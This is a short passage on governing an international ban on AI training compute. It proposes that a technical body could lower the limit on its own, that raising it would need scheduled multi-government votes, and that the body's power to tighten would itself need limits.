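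A ban that people enforce themselves should probably have different rules for tightening and loosening. A technical body could lower a compute limit on its own as algorithms improved. Raising the limit would need the consent of several governments, which would have to vote at fixed intervals so that nobody could keep the question off the agenda. The ban would stay in force until such a vote succeeded. The technical body's power would also need to be restricted, because an overly cautious body could keep lowering the limit until it banned the computers used for weather forecasting.
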